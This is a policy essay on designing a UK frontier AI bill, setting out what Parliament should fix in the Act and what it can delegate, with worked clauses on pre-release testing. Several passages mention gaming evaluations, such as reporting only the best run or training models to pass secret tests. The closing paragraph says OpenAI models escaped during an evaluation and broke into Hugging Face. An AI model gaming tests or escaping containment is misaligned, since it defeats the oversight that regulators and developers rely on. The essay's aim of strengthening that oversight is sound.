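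The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers' safety principles for self-driving cars to aim to meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The UK government (2024) revised the clause on these principles while the bill was in the Lords, where peers could debate the wording and propose their own.

The Act still leaves much to be decided later, since the UK government counted 35 provisions with delegated powers in the bill. But if a minister wrote principles that let cars drive worse than a careful human, somebody could challenge those principles in court. The number of delegated powers matters less than whether the Act sets a standard that courts can hold ministers to.

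The Hansard Society says an acceptable framework bill must contain an initial set of rules and a power to update them. It also wants ministers to admit that they are proposing a framework bill and explain why no other approach would work.

### Applying the tests to ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues for an AI Safety and Security Bill in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. The Society for Computers and Law lists the ten gaps the committee found in the UK's safeguards. The table divides a remedy for each gap between an Act and later rules. The division follows the tests above and isn't the committee's own.

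| Gap in UK safeguards | What the Act should settle | What can be left for later |
|---|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | The kinds of harm, the standard developers must meet and who has to prove it | Technical signs that a model is close to the limit |
| No legal power to access models | The regulator's right to examine models, documents and staff, and the penalty for refusing | Security arrangements and file formats |
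| No independent checks of safety claims | The duty to have them, and the evaluators' independence and access | Evaluators' qualifications |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | A duty to contain and monitor models from the start of training | Security specifications and monitoring methods |
| No compulsory safety assessment before deployment | The duty, outside review and a ban on release without them | Test methods and report templates |
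| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | What counts, the longest permitted delay and who receives the report | The form, and shorter deadlines for some incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development | The grounds, who decides, for how long and how to appeal | The format of notices |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A stricter standard before the public can download a model | Ways to check whether safeguards survive modification |
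| Inadequate liability and redress | Who pays, for which harms and with what defences | Claim forms and inflation adjustments |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Who has protection, for which disclosures, and the remedy | The design of reporting channels |

The power to halt a model needs especially clear limits. Parliament can't vote on whether to stop each training run, but it can decide in advance what would justify stopping one. If the Act merely let ministers "provide for the suspension of models" by regulation, a minister could make the power useless or use it against a company the government disliked.

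Almost all whistleblower protections need to be in the Act itself. Former employees told the committee about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. An engineer deciding whether to report a danger needs to know that the law already protects her. Regulations made a year later won't help if she has already lost her job.

The committee would place several duties on the developers of "designated" high-risk systems. If a minister designates the systems, no developer has these duties until the minister acts, just as Canada's Bill C-34 covers no chatbot until cabinet chooses a number. The Act therefore needs a starting definition. A formula based on the largest training run to date would adjust as training runs grow, so it would not become outdated like a fixed compute threshold.

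### How much risk is too much?

Developers assured the business committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Parliamentarians disagree about who should set a limit instead. The business committee would leave the decision to ministers. Alex Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which also called for a bill. He wants a single AI regulator to "set policy", according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

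Setting a numerical limit on risk would be a political choice, even though the limit would look technical. Suppose a minister limits each frontier model to a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If 20 such models are in use for ten years and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2%. With 165 models, the number that Kumar and Manning forecast above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, the chance is about 15%. Engineers can calculate these figures, but they have no special authority on whether the public should accept them. Also, no one can yet measure a one-in-10,000 risk from a model.

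Parliament can set a safety standard without specifying a number. The Act could list the harms it is meant to prevent and, like the Automated Vehicles Act, compare the risk with something familiar. For biological weapons, the test could be whether a model gives an untrained person much more help than they could get without any AI. If the comparison included help from existing AI models, each dangerous model would make the next one look acceptable.

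No similar comparison exists for loss of control. Statisticians can estimate how safe a careful driver is because people crash cars often enough, but there is no record of AI takeovers from which to estimate a normal rate.

The Act should also say who bears the burden of proof, which can be done in one sentence and requires no scientific knowledge. Under Anthropic's draft American bill, the government would have to convince a judge that a model was dangerous. A British law could instead require the developer to convince the regulator that a model was safe enough. When the evidence is thin, whoever has to prove the case usually loses, so this choice may matter more than the exact limit.

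Developers would object, correctly, that nobody can prove a model is safe, and a strict version of the rule would block some harmless releases. Legislators should debate how much proof to demand, because a minister who decided this later would in effect decide how many frontier models the country gets. Regulations could set more precise limits as measurement improves.

### Who chooses the tests?

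Test methods belong in regulations or guidance, because the best method this year may be useless next year. But some rules about testing don't depend on the method. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time. If the company can run the test five times and report only the best result, the model has about an 83% chance of passing at least once. A duty to report every run would be as useful in 2030 as today, so it belongs in the Act. So does a rule against making an evaluator's fee depend on the result. Illinois has already put that rule in its statute.

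The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee calls compulsory guidance a contradiction in terms and treats it as a form of disguised legislation. By that standard, a test that companies have to run should at least be in regulations. Ministers may be tempted to put it in guidance instead, because they can often change guidance without a vote.

Regulations could name the capability to test for and let the regulator choose the protocol. That would be *sub-delegation*, in which a minister passes on part of a power that Parliament has granted. The committee considers this potentially worse than ordinary delegation, because the final rule is even further from Parliament. It wants any such power to be limited and specific. A power to choose how to test for one named capability would probably qualify, but a power to write "safety protocols" would not.

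The questions in some tests also have to stay secret. A draft regulation that listed questions about making a virus more infectious would help people who want to do harm. Developers could also train their models to give harmless answers to those questions, which would invalidate the test. The regulator could publish what each test measures and how reliable it is, and show the questions only to experts with security clearance and a few MPs, though this would be less open than an ordinary consultation.

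### Ways to limit a delegated power

The UK government advises departments to make powers no wider than necessary, and to add more safeguards to wider powers. Its suggested safeguards include limits on scope, compulsory consultation and expiry dates. Legislatures have tried most of these, with mixed results.

An Act can set criteria for a power by stating what it is for and what ministers must achieve with it. A court can apply a standard such as "careful and competent human drivers" much more easily than "significant", the only guidance that Bill C-34 offers on its user threshold.

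The Act can contain a **default rule** that applies until somebody makes regulations. In 1984 the US Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed its final deadline in May 1990, the law would ban companies from disposing of the remaining untreated waste on land. Companies therefore had a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency met the deadline.

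But legislators may cancel or postpone a default that is too awkward, as they did with the EU's high-risk duties. A default is more likely to survive if companies can reasonably comply with it before anyone fills in the details.

A deadline for ministers is much weaker without a default that applies if they miss it. In 2008 Congress gave the US transportation department three years to write a rule on rear visibility, because drivers were reversing over small children. The department postponed the rule several times, safety groups sued, and it finally issued the rule in March 2014, three years late. Not all new cars had to comply until May 2018. The delay cost manufacturers nothing, so they had little reason to press the department to act sooner.

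Parliament can let ministers change a rule in one direction only. *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers*, in Solicitors Journal, describes how Parliament let ministers replace laws that came from the EU after Brexit, but not in a way that increased regulation overall. The limit was rather soft, because that Act left ministers to judge the overall burden themselves.

An AI Act could use the same device in the opposite direction. Ministers could shorten the deadline for reporting an incident, for example, but would need a new Act to lengthen it. This works well for deadlines and maximum fines but less well for tests, because experts may disagree about whether a new test is stricter than the old one. It can also preserve a mistake, since a minister who set an unworkable one-hour deadline couldn't undo it. The Act could avoid this by letting ministers restore the original deadline but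 not exceed it.

**An Act can set an expiry date for ministers' powers.** The Brexit power expired on 23 June 2026, so ministers who want to reform the EU laws it covered now generally need a bill. Solicitors Journal points out that Parliament may scrutinise these reforms more closely than it did the original laws.

An expiry date limits a power less if Parliament can extend the power in a single vote. MPs renewed the temporary provisions of the Coronavirus Act 2020 by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Ending ministers' power to change a safety duty after five years would give Parliament a reason to look at the subject again, but ending the duty itself would let companies wait until it no longer applied.

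Ministers can publish draft regulations with a bill to show how they would use a power, but a later minister can still write different ones. The health department published six drafts with the Medicines and Medical Devices Bill, along with a 66-page memorandum, and the Lords committee still criticised it for playing down how broad the powers were.

The law can require ministers to review how it is working and report on it. Parallel Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill Debate* (2018) records Baroness Sugg adding such a duty to the part of the bill on self-driving cars. The report was due within two years of ministers first publishing a list of self-driving vehicles. Ministers had listed no vehicles by the time Parliament voted to replace the system in 2024, so there was nothing to report on.

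A review of an AI Act should therefore be due on a fixed date, particularly if the review is meant to find out why ministers haven't used their powers. It also needs to cover the regulations properly. In the government's standard review of an Act, the responsible department writes a memorandum with a preliminary assessment of the main regulations, and a committee of MPs then decides whether to investigate further.

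### The Hansard Society's plan for better scrutiny

All these limits would matter less if Parliament examined regulations properly. The Hansard Society has proposed replacing almost the entire system for examining them. Ministers would present nearly all regulations in draft, instead of signing most of them first. A new office of specialist staff would analyse each draft, and a joint committee of MPs and peers would then sort the drafts into two groups. Most would raise no important issue, and ministers could make them law immediately.

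The others would need closer scrutiny. In the Commons they would go to permanent committees, which could question ministers, officials and outside experts before debating a draft. Their members would have time to learn a subject such as AI, unlike members of the temporary committees that debate regulations today.

MPs still couldn't rewrite a regulation directly, but they could approve it with conditions by amending the approval motion to describe concerns that the minister must address before signing. For example, if a minister wanted to extend the deadline for reporting AI incidents from seven days to 90, an MP who thought 14 days was enough could propose approval on condition that the minister changed the new deadline to 14 days.

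A government majority could defeat the condition. But government backbenchers might be more willing to vote for 14 days than to reject a whole set of safety regulations, so ministers would have to take their views more seriously.

The Lords part of the plan is more contentious. Peers could ask the Commons to "think again" about a regulation before approving it. Lord Strathclyde recommended a similar procedure in 2015, in his review after the government's defeat over tax credits. The Lords Delegated Powers Committee objected that his options would shift power from Parliament to the government. The same objection would apply to the Hansard Society's plan if peers had to give up their veto in exchange.

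Introducing the plan would also be awkward. It would eventually require changes to the Statutory Instruments Act 1946, though the Hansard Society suggests that until then each new bill could include a clause setting the old procedures aside. The Lords Constitution Committee, in UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*, complains that Parliament does little more than rubber-stamp regulations, but it advises against creating new enhanced procedures in individual Acts because the existing variety already makes regulations hard to understand and scrutinise. An AI bill that tried conditional approval would add to that variety, at least until Parliament reformed the whole system.

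### A duty to test before release

UK regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights points out. A bill could give them that power without fixing any particular test in law. In plain English, the main clause might read:

1. A developer must test a frontier model for the serious risks listed in this Act, by the best methods available, before releasing it or using it for the company's own work.
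2. An independent evaluator with full access to the model must review the tests.
3. The developer must send every result to the regulator at least 30 days before release or internal use.
4. The regulator may delay or prohibit release or internal use unless the developer shows that the risks are acceptably low under the standard in this Act. The developer may appeal to a court.
5. The maximum penalty is 3% of worldwide turnover.
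6. These duties begin on 1 January 2028, whether or not anyone has made regulations.

A separate definition would cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. Once the Act covered a model, that model would stay covered however large later models became.

Ministers could use regulations to require particular tests, set the format for results, add risks to the list and lengthen the 30-day period. They would first have to publish a draft, consult on it for 60 days and win a vote in both Houses. The regulations couldn't remove a risk that Parliament had listed, exempt a company or reduce the notice period below 30 days. The power to make regulations would expire after five years unless Parliament renewed it by an Act, but the duties and any existing regulations would continue.

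| Event | What happens under the bill |
|---|---|
| Researchers develop a better test of hacking ability | Developers have to use it once it is the best available; ministers can also make it compulsory |
| Ministers never make any regulations | The duties still begin on 1 January 2028 |
| A new kind of serious risk appears | Ministers can add it after a consultation and a vote in both Houses |
| A later government wants to cut the notice period to five days | It needs a new Act, which MPs and peers can amend |
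| A court strikes down a regulation requiring a particular test | The general duty to test remains |

This arrangement answers most of the argument for flexibility, because the tests can change as quickly as the technology does. It also applies the most scrutiny to changes that would weaken protection. A government could strengthen the duties through regulations alone but would need a new Act to weaken them. A government with a majority could still pass that Act, but it would have to introduce a bill, defend it through every stage and let members propose amendments.

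Companies would probably complain that "the best methods available" is too vague. The regulator could publish guidance on methods it considers good, and a company that followed the guidance would have evidence that it had complied. Following the guidance shouldn't guarantee immunity, because a company might know that an approved test had stopped working.

The 30-day period is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer discovers that criminals are using its model to break into hospital computer systems, and it has a safer version ready. It would have to wait 30 days to release that version while the attacks continued, and ministers couldn't shorten the period by regulation. Parliament would have to anticipate this and include an exception for urgent safety fixes in the Act. The more of the law Parliament puts in the Act, the more of these cases it has to anticipate, which is a good reason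 to keep the clause short.

The duty also wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation. A developer has to run a model to test it before release, so the Act would need a separate duty to contain models during training and testing. That duty would have to apply before the first test began.
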